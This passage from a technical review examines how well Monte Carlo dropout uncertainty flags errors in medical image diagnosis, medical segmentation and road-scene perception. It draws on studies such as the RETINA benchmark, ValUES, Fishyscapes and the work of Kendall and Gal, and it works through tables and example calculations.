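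The UK's National Health Service requires screening for sight-threatening retinopathy to have at least 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity (the share of healthy eyes correctly called healthy). The British Diabetic Association had earlier recommended 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. On the separate collection, the networks met both standards without referring any photographs. On the main test set, they had to refer up to 30% of the photographs to meet them, depending on the standard, the network and the disease threshold.

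### Thresholds chosen in advance

Dolezal and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, fixed the threshold between low-confidence and high-confidence predictions in advance, as a clinic would have to, whereas Leibig and colleagues ranked a finished test set. Dolezal's networks distinguished two kinds of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on microscope slides of tissue. The researchers calculated the threshold from the training data and kept it the same for two large outside datasets from several institutions. Nobody marked the tumours on the slides beforehand.

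High-confidence predictions were more accurate than predictions made without an uncertainty estimate, both in cross-validation and on the outside slides. They were also accurate for the same two kinds of cancer in organs other than the lung. This is good evidence that a confidence threshold can work at a new hospital, but weaker evidence about unknown diseases, because every slide belonged to one of the two classes the networks had learned. A hospital would also need to know how many of its own slides fell below the threshold, since a very strict one could make high-confidence predictions accurate by passing only the easiest slides.

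Other groups have also used this approach. *Uncertainty-aware deep-learning model for prediction of supratentorial hematoma expansion* (2024) applies it to head scans to predict whether a brain bleed will grow, using 100 passes and a dropout rate of 0.2.

*Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning* (2026) uses 256 passes and an unusually high dropout rate of 70%. The network grades tissue for HER2, a protein whose level helps doctors choose a treatment for breast cancer. Average uncertainty was lower for correct grades than for the various kinds of wrong grade. But a group of errors with high average uncertainty can still include a few with low uncertainty.

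### American training images, Indian patients

The RETINA benchmark, by Band and colleagues, is a harder test of referral. They trained networks to detect moderate or worse retinopathy on 35,126 American retinal photographs, then tested them on 42,670 more from the same source and 2,929 from India. The Indian photographs came from different cameras and were noticeably noisier. They report that 49% of the Indian eyes had no retinopathy, compared with 74% of the American ones.

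Every method used ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. Band and colleagues tried at least 32 combinations of settings for each method, kept the one that did best on held-out American images, and retrained it from six random starting points. MC dropout used five passes per image, and the researchers used predictive entropy to choose which images to refer. The deep ensemble averaged three networks. The table also includes mean-field variational inference, a Bayesian method that samples each weight independently from its own bell curve.

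| Method | Test images | AUROC, no referral | AUROC, 50% referred | AUROC, 70% referred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | American | 0.874 | 0.911 | 0.949 |
| MC dropout | American | 0.914 | 0.953 | 0.974 |
| Deep ensemble | American | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.950 |
| Mean-field inference | American | 0.833 | 0.855 | 0.882 |
| Ordinary network | Indian | 0.922 | 0.801 | 0.554 |
| MC dropout | Indian | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.653 |
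| Deep ensemble | Indian | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.674 |
| Mean-field inference | Indian | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.930 |

On the American images, MC dropout was the best single-network method at every referral rate. Only an ensemble of three dropout networks did better. Part of MC dropout's lead over the ordinary network may come from training with dropout, because Band and colleagues describe the ordinary network as trained with weight decay alone.

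On the Indian images, referring the most uncertain cases greatly lowered dropout's AUROC on the remaining ones. The deep ensemble's AUROC fell almost as much. Mean-field inference had the lowest AUROC before referral, but it was the only one of the four methods whose AUROC improved with referral.

Accuracy changed less. With MC dropout, it rose from 86.8% on all the Indian images to 88.1% after 50% referral and 88.2% after 70%. The share of wrong diagnoses that were referred can be calculated from these figures. If the error rate is e on all images and e′ on those left after referring a share r, the share of errors referred is 1 − (1 − r)e′/e. For 50% referral with MC dropout, this is 1 − 0.5 × 11.9/13.2, or 55%.

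| Method | American, 50% referred | American, 70% referred | Indian, 50% referred | Indian, 70% referred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Ordinary network | 82% | 91% | 55% | 68% |
| MC dropout | 86% | 94% | 55% | 73% |
| Deep ensemble | 86% | 94% | 70% | 76% |
| Mean-field inference | 81% | 91% | 75% | 86% |

On the American images, dropout was only slightly better than softmax confidence at finding the errors, a much smaller advantage than Leibig and colleagues found. On the Indian images, it was no better at 50% referral. At that rate, specialists would have read about 1,460 Indian photographs and found around 212 of the 387 wrong diagnoses, compared with about 193 if the photographs had been chosen at random.

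Band and colleagues describe most methods' uncertainty on the Indian images as no better than random referral. This is roughly true of MC dropout, which was slightly better than random by the share of errors found but much worse by the AUROC on the remaining images, which random referral would have left at about 0.94. If the specialists made no mistakes, referring half of the images would still have reduced the errors from 387 to about 174, but referring a random half would have achieved almost all of that reduction.

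### How accuracy can rise while the AUROC falls

Accuracy counts every image equally. The AUROC compares diseased eyes with healthy ones, so a few errors in a group that has become small can lower it a lot.

Suppose 880 images remain after 70% referral, about as many as in the Indian test. Of these, 730 are diseased, and all of them score 0.99. The other 150 are healthy, but only 46 of them score 0.01, while 104 score 0.99.

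1. The network is right about 730 + 46 = 776 images out of 880, so its accuracy is 88.2%.
2. A randomly chosen healthy eye scores below a diseased one in 46 cases out of 150 and ties with it in the other 104. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC is (46 + 52)/150, or 0.653.

These are the two figures that Band and colleagues report for MC dropout at 70% referral. The real scores were surely less tidy, but the example shows that the two figures are compatible.

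The accuracy and AUROC would be identical if the example were reversed, with 730 healthy eyes and 150 diseased ones, and the network confidently missed 104 of the diseased eyes. That result would be far more dangerous. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when the eyes with the highest disease scores are diseased, suggests that this did not happen. It would be about 0.88 in the first example and about 0.4 in the reversed one. For MC dropout on the Indian images, Band and colleagues report 0.888 with no referral and an average of 0.916 over all referral rates. The confident errors were therefore probably in large part healthy eyes that the network called diseased. This is an inference from summary figures, and a hospital would want a count of missed patients.

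### Why the ROC curve gave no warning

The networks appeared to work better on the Indian images than on the American ones when judged only by the ordinary ROC curve. MC dropout's AUROC was 0.940 on the Indian images and 0.914 on the American ones. Only the dropout methods met the UK's screening standard on the American test set, but nearly all the methods met it on the Indian one.

The ROC curve shows how well the disease scores separate ill from healthy eyes across all the images. It does not use the uncertainty score, and it stays the same if every disease score rises but their order doesn't change. Such a rise can change which images the referral rule selects, because predictive entropy is highest at a probability of 50%.

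Suppose a new camera adds a haze that the network partly mistakes for disease. Scores for eyes that could be either healthy or diseased rise from around 0.5 to 0.95, and scores for clearly healthy eyes rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The order is the same, so the AUROC is unchanged. But the clinic now refers the clearly healthy eyes and accepts the network's diagnosis on the doubtful ones. This would fit the pattern of confident false positives, although Band and colleagues did not test this explanation.

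Other results from the benchmark are consistent with a change in the scores. The calibration error of MC dropout rose from 0.03 on the American images to 0.09 on the Indian ones. Uncertainty should have been higher on the Indian images, because the network made more errors on them, but a randomly chosen Indian image had higher entropy than a randomly chosen American one only 38% of the time. A clinic that kept its American threshold would therefore probably have referred a smaller share of the Indian patients, and staff would not have noticed the problem from the referral rate.

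The higher rate of disease among the Indian patients doesn't explain the failure. When Band and colleagues resampled the Indian images to match the American mix of disease stages, the AUROC before referral rose further, but referral worked only slightly better. They suspect that the equipment or the patients' characteristics caused the failure.

Results improved when Band and colleagues chose the settings again using 733 labelled Indian images alongside the American ones, though they did not train the model on the Indian images. MC dropout's AUROC on the Indian test images, averaged over all referral rates, rose from 0.797 to 0.861, and its average accuracy rose from 88.9% to 90.8%. A hospital could label several hundred images, but it would have to know before using the model that its images differ from the training images.

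### Severe disease missing from the training data

In the second RETINA test, Band and colleagues left images of severe disease out of the training data. All 3,524 test eyes had severe or very advanced retinopathy, so every error was a false negative.

MC dropout did very well. It missed about 480 eyes, and only about nine of those misses remained after the more uncertain half of the eyes were referred. The ordinary network and the deep ensemble each missed about 900, and after the same referral about 120 misses remained for the ordinary network and about 180 for the ensemble. Mean-field inference, which had performed best on the Indian images, gave many of its wrong answers here with low uncertainty.

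A clinic would probably not get quite the same result, because it would apply one threshold to all patients, whether or not their disease was severe. Severe cases tended to have lower uncertainty than the rest, so a threshold that referred half of all patients would refer fewer than half of those with severe disease, and more than nine misses could go unreferred.

Dropout probably did better here because the network had already learned the relevant signs from moderate disease, so its uncertainty was concentrated in the eyes where those signs were faint. A change of camera, by contrast, can alter the appearance of every eye, healthy or not.

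### Outcomes after radiotherapy

Some medical models predict what will happen to a patient, which is harder than recognising a disease already visible. In *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026) studied four such models for people receiving radiotherapy for head and neck cancer in Groningen, the Netherlands. Two predicted side effects (difficulty swallowing and a dry mouth) after six months. The other two predicted survival after two years and whether the cancer would stay under control in and around its original site. All four combined scans with clinical information, and the two for side effects also used the planned radiation dose.

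MacRae and colleagues compared 50 dropout passes with an ensemble of ten networks and with test-time augmentation, which runs an unchanged network on 50 slightly altered versions of the input, such as rotated or flipped scans. They tested the side-effect models on 241 patients and the other two on 85.

| Method | Swallowing | Dry mouth | Survival | Local control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
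| MC dropout | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The figures are AUROCs for predicting the outcome. Only test-time augmentation on swallowing did significantly worse than the ordinary network, and no method did significantly better, so dropout did not clearly reduce accuracy. Accuracy generally rose with certainty for both dropout and the ensemble, and the relationship was closest for the ensemble. Test-time augmentation was erratic on the side-effect models. MacRae and colleagues suggest this is because an alteration that makes sense for a scan, such as added noise, may make little sense for a radiation dose or a patient's records.

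Removing the half of the patients with the most uncertain predictions raised accuracy in predicting difficulty swallowing from about 80% to over 90%, so that half contained at least three-quarters of the errors. This is encouraging, but only 22% of the patients developed difficulty swallowing, so a model that predicted no difficulty for anyone would be right about 78% of the time. If the remaining half consisted mostly of low-risk patients, accuracy could exceed 90% even if the model missed many of the few who developed difficulty.

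Entropy and variance were the most reliable measures of uncertainty, while mutual information was unstable. For dry mouth, predictions with lower mutual information between dropout passes were not consistently more accurate. When the passes nearly agree, mutual information is so small that random variation from using only 50 passes can exceed it.

Dropout's uncertainty also did not fall when the models were trained on more patients. Osband's objection would lead us to expect this, but MacRae and colleagues offer another explanation. They suspect that most of the uncertainty is aleatoric, because scans and clinical records cannot fully determine how someone will feel or whether they will survive, and that the models underestimated it when they were trained on few patients. All of the patients came from one hospital, so these results don't show whether the ranking would hold at another.

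### Confident misses and specialists' time

Overall accuracy can hide poor results on the disease that matters most. *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2019) found that averaging dropout passes improved the performance of three networks by 1.4% to 2.2%. The best network improved by 6.1% on basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that seldom spreads, but did not improve significantly on melanoma, which is much more likely to kill. These figures measure the diagnoses rather than the uncertainty score, which should also be evaluated separately for each disease.

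The score's performance also needs to be broken down by patient group. MacRae and colleagues found similar patterns for cancers of the larynx and the pharynx, which is a useful check within one hospital. But this does not show whether the score works equally well for patients of different sexes, ages or ethnic backgrounds.

The severe retinopathy test is the best evidence that dropout uncertainty can find missed disease, because every error in that test was a missed case. Leibig and colleagues also found that uncertainty varied more among eyes with a low predicted probability of disease than among eyes with a high one, so it could help separate missed disease from healthy eyes.

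In screening, however, a clinic may be able to find the same misses without an uncertainty score. It normally sends everyone whom the model calls diseased to a specialist. Suppose it also refers, as uncertain, every eye with an average probability of disease between 20% and 80%. It then refers everyone above 20%, just as it would if it ignored uncertainty and lowered its threshold for disease to 20%. With two classes, this holds for any rule based on predictive entropy, because entropy depends only on the average probability. Dropout can still help by making that average more accurate. But to justify a separate uncertainty score, a manufacturer would have to show that, for the same number of referrals, disagreement between the passes finds misses that a lower disease threshold would not. Leibig and colleagues got similar results from entropy and the standard deviation, which suggests that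 any such advantage is small, at least for retinal photographs.

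## How well does it mark errors in outlines of organs and tumours?

MC dropout tends to give high uncertainty where the border of an organ or tumour is doubtful, which can help someone check an outline. It is less reliable at flagging scans on which the whole outline has failed, and there is little evidence that it finds tumours the network has missed altogether.

Segmentation assigns a class, such as tumour or background, to every pixel of an image. Hospitals can use the resulting outlines to measure a tumour or plan radiotherapy. The Dice score is the usual measure of quality. It is twice the number of pixels that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the sum of the two regions' sizes, and ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

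The Dice score is a poor guide to how much an error matters. Suppose a scan shows a square tumour 100 pixels wide, and the network leaves out a strip one pixel wide along every side. The Dice score is 0.98. The same mistake on a tumour 10 pixels wide gives 0.78. If a scan contains both tumours, and the network outlines the large one perfectly but misses the small one, the score is 0.995, the highest of the three, even though this error is the most likely to harm the patient.

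### Doubtful borders

Uncertainty is concentrated at borders, as in Kendall and Gal's street scenes, and even experts draw these borders differently. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) measured how well uncertainty maps match experts' disagreements on CT scans of lung nodules (small growths that may be benign or cancerous). Four experts had outlined each nodule. The researchers trained the networks on nodules with visible texture, then tested them on other textured nodules and on nodules without texture. MC dropout used ten passes and the ensemble had five networks. The table gives the correlation between each pixel's uncertainty and the experts' disagreement about that pixel.

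| Method | Familiar nodules | Unfamiliar nodules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| MC dropout | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Stochastic segmentation network | 0.63 | 0.51 |

MC dropout marked errors slightly better than the ensemble and much better than a single network's softmax confidence. The stochastic segmentation network, which learns to produce several plausible outlines for the same image, did best.

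*An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty–Error Correlation* (Saumya B, 2025) examined the network's own errors rather than disagreement between experts, using 3,064 MRI slices of brain tumours from 233 patients. The network had a dropout rate of 0.3 and ran 50 times on each test slice. The correlation between a pixel's variance across those runs and whether its label was wrong averaged 0.30 to 0.38, depending on how Saumya B flipped, rotated or rescaled the training images. Among pixels on the predicted border, the correlation was between 0.00 and 0.05.

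Saumya B measured a rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.12 between variance and error over the whole image, but the highest possible value was only about 0.13. If a share e of the pixels is wrong and no two pixels have the same variance, the correlation cannot exceed √(3e(1 − e)), even if every wrong pixel has a higher variance than every right one. The size of the tumours and the network's precision and recall suggest that only about 0.6% of the pixels were wrong, which gives the limit of 0.13. The variance must therefore have ranked most wrong pixels above most right ones.

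That is fairly easy, however, because most of the correctly labelled pixels lie deep in the background. The average variance on the predicted border was 9 to 20 times the average over the whole image, and segmentation errors usually lie near borders. Ranking pixels by their distance from the predicted outline might have worked just as well. A radiologist can already see the outline and would want to know which stretch of it is wrong, but the variance gave almost no information about that.

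This result comes from one network and one measure of uncertainty, and Saumya B warns against applying it to others. Border pixels tend to have average probabilities near 50%, so their variances may not differ much. Saumya B also seems to have divided the data by slice instead of by patient, which would have made the test easier than one on new patients' scans.

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, studied photographs of retinal blood vessels, which are so thin that much of each vessel is border. The mutual information between 30 dropout passes separated wrong pixels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.833 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.881 for test-time augmentation with six flips and rotations. But Maganti also reports 0.838 for 30 dropout passes in a comparison of different numbers of passes, so it is unclear whether the ensemble was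 better than dropout, though test-time augmentation was better than both in either case. Maganti assigned the single network an AUROC of 0.5 on the grounds that one pass gives no uncertainty, so the results do not show whether dropout beats softmax confidence.

Maganti then used the uncertainty to choose pixels for a human to review. A threshold on dropout's mutual information selected 33% of the pixels, which contained about 51% of the errors, as calculated from the reported error rates. A second rule multiplied the mutual information by a factor that is 1 when the average probability is 50% and falls to 0 as that probability approaches 0% or 100%. This rule selected only 11% of the pixels, which contained about 54% of the errors. Much of the useful information was therefore in the average prediction, as Leibig and colleagues' results had suggested for whole photographs.

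### One score for the whole scan

Kahl and colleagues doubt that anyone would refer individual pixels to an expert. A hospital usually has to accept or reject the whole outline, so it needs to combine the pixel scores into a single number. The method it uses for this step, called aggregation, can change which scans get flagged.

A network processes three hypothetical scans of the same size and gives each pixel an uncertainty between 0 and 1. In the first scan, it outlines a large organ correctly, and each of the 400 pixels on the border has an uncertainty of 0.5. In the second, it outlines a small tumour with 40 border pixels, also at 0.5 each, but wrongly includes a 10-by-10-pixel block of healthy tissue, where each pixel has an uncertainty of 0.9. In the third, it misses a tumour and labels every pixel as background with an uncertainty of 0.

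| Aggregation | Large organ, correct | Small tumour, wrong | Missed tumour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum over all pixels | 200 | 110 | 0 |
| Highest sum in any 10-by-10 patch | About 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Average of the pixels above 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0 |

The sum gives the correct outline the highest uncertainty because that outline has the longest border. Averaging over the whole image would rank the outlines the same way. Kahl and colleagues found this problem in real scans, where the summed dropout uncertainty rose with nodule size. The patch and threshold methods pick out the bad outline in this example. None of the three methods flags the missed tumour.

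Neither the patch method nor the threshold method is always better. Kahl and colleagues tested how well each method separated familiar nodules from kinds absent from the training data. In one test, the unfamiliar nodules lacked texture. In the other, they were malignant, and the networks had been trained on benign nodules. The table gives the AUROC for each method, using total uncertainty.

| Method | No texture, patch | No texture, threshold | Malignant, patch | Malignant, threshold |
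| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| MC dropout | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

Switching from patches to a threshold raised MC dropout's AUROC from slightly below chance to 0.61 in the first test, but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.74 in the second. Both changes are larger than any gap between dropout and the ensemble. Nodule size may explain the high patch scores in the second test, because malignant nodules tend to be larger and their borders may fill more of the patch. If so, the AUROC of 0.90 partly reflects the detection of large nodules. The first test included only 20 nodules without texture, so its figures are rough.

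Kahl and colleagues recommend trying several aggregation methods on each new dataset, since this requires no retraining. A hospital would still need scans with known outlines to tell which method worked.

### Failed scans

In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) argue for testing failure detection directly instead of out-of-distribution detection, because a network may fail on only some of a new hospital's scans.

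Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a method marks errors well either. In 2019, Jungo and Reyes reported that common uncertainty methods were well calibrated over a whole dataset but often poorly calibrated for individual patients. Suppose that pixels with 80% confidence are right 95% of the time in one patient and 65% of the time in another. If both patients have equally many such pixels, 80% of them are right overall, so the calibration looks perfect even though the network is badly overconfident about the second patient, whose outline most needs checking. Easy background pixels can also hide poor calibration. In Maganti's retinal photographs, about 90% of the pixels had a predicted probability below 7% or above 93%, and these pixels dominate the average.

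Kahl and colleagues tested failure detection by measuring how well uncertainty scores identified images with low Dice scores. Ensembles did best in nearly every setting and test-time augmentation came close behind, so MC dropout usually ranked below both. But MC dropout was about average or better on calibration.

Zenk and colleagues compared methods on five public collections of three-dimensional scans, with test images that differed from the training data in realistic ways. The best method averaged the Dice score, a measure of overlap, between every pair of outlines produced by an ensemble of networks. If three networks produce outlines with pairwise scores of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the average is 0.95 and the hospital would probably accept the outline. If one network includes a neighbouring organ, the two scores involving its outline fall sharply and lower the average.

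This method compares outlines directly instead of adding up pixel scores, so a large organ is not penalised for its long border. It may be too strict with small objects, though, because a one-pixel disagreement lowers their Dice score much more. Dropout passes can also supply the outlines, and the measure comes from earlier work that used MC dropout. But if the passes all make the same mistake, their outlines will match and the score will be high. Zenk and colleagues add that a fair comparison has to include the quality of the outlines, since adding dropout layers can make them worse.

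*Reliable Radiologic Skeletal Muscle Area Assessment* (Ahmed, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compared dropout with an ensemble in networks that outline muscle on a CT slice of the lower back to measure its area. A small muscle area can be a sign of cachexia, the severe wasting that many cancer patients suffer. The two methods outlined the muscle almost equally well, with average Dice scores of 0.968 for dropout and 0.970 for the ensemble. The table shows how closely several scores tracked the error in muscle area on 25 slices from patients with gastroesophageal cancer.

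| Score for the slice | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average probability of the predicted class | −0.863 | −0.842 |
| Average entropy | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Average variance between runs | 0.720 | 0.866 |
| Variation in muscle area between runs | 0.296 | 0.910 |

The first row is negative because a confident prediction should have a small error. Recalibrating the probabilities gave −0.813, which was no better than the ensemble's original figure. Dropout was as good as the ensemble on the two scores that depend only on the averaged prediction, but worse on the two that measure disagreement, particularly disagreement about the area.

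The dropout method here was unusual because each of its 20 runs averaged the outputs of five networks, which would have hidden any differences between them. Random changes along the border would also have largely cancelled out in the total area. If every run labelled the same patch of other tissue as muscle, the area would be wrong but would hardly vary between runs. The ensemble combined ten networks of two different designs, which were more likely to label such a patch differently.

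All of these correlations depend on a few badly outlined slices. The dropout method's area was within 2.5% of the manual measurement on 20 of the 25 slices, but the worst error was 22.6%, and one or two errors of that size can largely determine a correlation.

Ahmed and colleagues' results for other cancers, for which they used only the ensemble, show that a score can correlate with error and still be a poor guide to which slices to refer. On slices from patients with colorectal cancer, the average variance had a correlation of 0.57 with the error, which they describe as strong. Yet a threshold that flagged 68% of the slices caught only 71% of those with errors above 2.5%, hardly better than choosing slices at random. For ovarian cancer, flagging 36% of slices caught 46% of such errors. The score may be better at finding large errors than ones of around 3%, but a clinic would have to check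 this before relying on it.

### Blurred and noisy images

Maganti also degraded the retinal photographs with noise and blur, and in the strong version reduced their resolution fourfold. Maganti does not name the uncertainty method used here, but it was probably MC dropout, because the Dice score and AUROC of the vessel predictions on the original images match those for dropout and not those for test-time augmentation. The error-detection figure of 0.765 doesn't match either of the two figures reported elsewhere in the paper for 30 dropout passes, so the table is more useful for its trend than for its exact values.

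| Images | Dice score | AUROC for wrong pixels | Share of errors among the 25% most uncertain pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.764 | 0.765 | 59% |
| Mildly degraded | 0.517 | 0.648 | 31% |
| Strongly degraded | 0.186 | 0.655 | 44% |

The last column follows from the error reductions that Maganti reports, assuming that the rule again selected a quarter of the pixels.

Maganti emphasises that under strong degradation the Dice score fell by 75% and the error-detection score by only 14%. But this understates the loss in error detection, because chance level is 0.5, not zero. The score fell from 0.265 above chance to 0.155 above it, a loss of about 42%. Mild degradation reduced error detection just as much, and is more worrying for a clinic because slight noise and blur could easily go unnoticed, while someone would probably notice a photograph that had lost most of its detail.

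Error detection worked much better on real photographs from two other collections, one of which was of children. The Dice score fell from 0.79 to 0.73 on both, but the AUROC for detecting wrong pixels stayed close to 0.85. These results also appear to come from MC dropout. They suggest that uncertainty estimates can still rank pixels about as well when the camera or patients change.

Maganti suggests that clinics flag whole images instead of pixels when the ranking gets worse. Five example photographs give the idea some support, since their average uncertainty rose steadily from 0.007 for the easiest to 0.019 for the hardest. But the results do not include the average uncertainty of the degraded images, so it is unclear whether this method would have flagged them.

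### Missed lesions

If a network overlooks a lesion, there may be no outline to check and no uncertain border around it. Maganti gives the example of a pixel whose probability of belonging to a vessel stays between 3% and 8% in all 30 dropout passes. If half of the passes gave 3% and half gave 8%, the mutual information would be about 0.01 bits out of a possible 1. The uncertainty map would show nothing unusual there, even if the pixel did belong to a vessel.

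Some misses are less confident. If the average probability inside a lesion is 40%, the network labels it as background, but the map shows a patch of high uncertainty away from any outline. Maganti reports that uncertainty rose where the network missed very thin vessels, more consistently with test-time augmentation than with dropout. Neither method reliably flagged bright artefacts that the network mistook for vessels. Maganti gives no counts for either kind of error.

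In early work on multiple sclerosis, Nair and colleagues (2020) came closer to the clinical problem by scoring whole lesions. They combined the dropout uncertainties of the pixels inside each detected lesion, and found that selecting detections by uncertainty worked better than using the network's probability alone. This can remove false detections, but lesions the network missed get no score. It could still help find more lesions indirectly, if having fewer false detections allowed a clinic to lower the probability required for a detection.

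The later studies do not fill this gap. Kahl and colleagues used small blocks of CT scans that each contained a nodule, so their networks never had to search a whole lung. Ahmed and colleagues outlined muscle, which every patient has. Benchmarks that define failure as a low Dice score also don't count most small missed lesions as failures, because the score can still be 0.995 after such a miss. A convincing test would count how many missed lesions and how many patches of healthy tissue had raised uncertainty. Until there is such evidence, a radiologist should not take low uncertainty across a map as a sign that the network has found every lesion.

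## How well does it detect errors and unknown objects in road scenes?

In road scenes, MC dropout gives some indication of where a network is wrong, though usually less than a deep ensemble does. It is much worse at finding objects the network never learned to recognise. In a 2021 test on varied roads, it found 37 of 388 obstacles, while plain softmax confidence found 133.

Driving software can use networks to label every pixel of an image, estimate the distance to what each pixel shows, and draw boxes around objects. Uncertainty estimates can fail differently in each task.

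### Dropout and a learned noise term

Kendall and Gal combined dropout with the learned noise level described earlier. A class label has no squared error to divide by the noise, so for labels they add the noise to the raw scores instead:

1. For each pixel, the network outputs a raw score for every class and a noise level.
2. During training, the software adds random noise of that size to the scores many times, applies the softmax each time, and averages the probabilities.
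3. The loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability of the correct class.

Suppose the network scores the wrong one of two classes 4 points higher than the correct one. Without noise, the correct class gets a probability of about 2% and the loss is 4.0. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the gap between the scores raises that probability to about 18% on average and reduces the loss to 1.7. If the network had scored the correct class 4 points higher, the same noise would have raised the loss from 0.02 to 0.2. Predicting high noise therefore lowers the average loss only for kinds of pixel that the network often gets wrong, which in this example means more than about 7% of the time.

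The noise term needs only one run of the network, because only the last step is repeated. Dropout was then added, with a rate of 0.2 and 50 passes. The table shows how each addition affected the predictions themselves. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the truth assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it, averaged over the classes. The depth results are for photographs with laser-measured distances of up to 70 metres.

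| Version | Street scenes, IoU | Depth, relative error | Depth, root-mean-square error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 67.1% | 0.167 | 3.92 |
| With learned noise | 67.4% | 0.149 | 3.93 |
| With dropout sampling | 67.2% | 0.162 | 3.87 |
| With both | 67.5% | 0.149 | 4.08 |

Most of the improvement came from the noise term. Adding dropout to it raised the IoU by 0.1 points, left the relative depth error unchanged and increased the root-mean-square error.

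The two kinds of uncertainty also ranked pixels in much the same way. Discarding the most uncertain pixels by either score made the remaining predictions more accurate, and the curves were very similar. Kendall and Gal suggest that when a model has only one of the scores, that score compensates for the missing one. For finding ordinary errors, dropout therefore offered little beyond the noise term, which takes less computation.

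"What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?" argues for dropout on the grounds that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty to recognise situations absent from their training data. It also argues that real-time Bayesian tools could have averted the 2016 trailer crash. In one of the paper's indoor pictures, the depth network had higher epistemic uncertainty on people, who were rare in its training set. This is encouraging because a car needs to notice rare kinds of objects.

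But their measurements compared whole indoor pictures with whole outdoor ones, which is easier than noticing one strange object in an otherwise normal street, as a car must. Even then, the depth network's average epistemic variance rose only from 2.78 on familiar scenes to 4.87 on unfamiliar ones. A version trained on a quarter of the data averaged 7.73 on familiar scenes, so a threshold that suited the first network would have been useless for the second.

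The method was also much too slow to run in real time. One pass took 150 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card of the day, and Kendall and Gal report that 50 passes often took 50 times as long. That is about 7.5 seconds, compared with the 1.2 seconds the car in the earlier braking example had to spare.

### Trained on simulated streets, tested on real ones

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, trained networks only on computer-generated street scenes and tested them on real ones. This made the whole scene different from the training data, which roughly simulates driving in new places and weather.

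One network labelled pixels. It was trained on 2,975 synthetic images and tested on 500 photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes taken mostly in German cities. Another network estimated depth from a camera image and lidar measurements that covered about 4% of the pixels. It was trained on 18,930 synthetic examples and tested on 1,000 real ones. Both networks had a dropout rate of 0.5 in some layers.

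Gustafsson and colleagues compared dropout passes with the same number of separately trained networks, which many earlier comparisons had not done. They also trained 16 dropout networks for depth and eight for labelling, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the results.

To see how well uncertainty ranked the errors, they removed the most uncertain pixels first and compared the remaining error with the error left after removing the least accurate pixels first. Suppose four pixels have depth errors of 8, 2, 1 and 1 metres. Removing the least accurate pixel leaves an average error of 1.3 metres. If the network is most uncertain about the pixel with the 2-metre error, removing that one leaves an average of 3.3 metres, a gap of 2 metres. The final score adds up these gaps as more pixels are removed, so a perfect ranking scores zero.

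For depth, the ensemble ranked the errors better than dropout did at every number of passes. Both improved similarly with more passes.

The ensemble and dropout differed more clearly in calibration. If a depth network is well calibrated, its 90% intervals, for example, should contain the true distance 90% of the time. Adding networks improved the ensemble's calibration, but adding passes made dropout's worse. With one pass, dropout's intervals reflect only the learned noise. Further passes add the spread between their predictions, which widens the intervals, while averaging usually makes the prediction more accurate. Calibration therefore most likely worsened because many of the intervals were already too wide. For a car, this would be less dangerous than intervals that are too narrow, because it would lead to needless caution more than to missed hazards.

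In the labelling task, dropout was instead overconfident. Extra passes improved its ranking and calibration, but the calibration stopped improving while the network was still somewhat overconfident. The ensemble improved faster and ended up slightly underconfident.

Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that ensembles should be the default choice, but they acknowledge that dropout has many more settings to adjust and that careful tuning might close the gap on a particular task. Their test covers changes in the appearance of known classes, such as the difference between synthetic and real cars. It does not measure how well either method detects unknown objects, such as a sofa in the road.

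### Unknown objects in familiar streets

In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) tested whether uncertainty picked out the pixels of unknown objects. They used networks trained on Cityscapes and objects that belonged to none of its 19 classes. One test set had 1,000 street images with pasted-in objects such as cows, sofas and boats, some with synthetic fog. Another had 275 real photographs from *Lost & Found*, which used the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. These showed small hazards that people had put on the ground in German streets and car parks.

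Dropout's score was the mutual information between passes. The table compares it with the entropy of an ordinary softmax and with three methods built or adapted for the purpose:

- The "unknown" class is an extra output trained on the parts of Cityscapes images that fit no class.
- The Dirichlet network predicts a whole distribution over the class probabilities, and training makes that distribution flat for the same leftover pixels.
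- The feature-density method leaves the labelling network alone and trains a second model to judge how common its internal features are.

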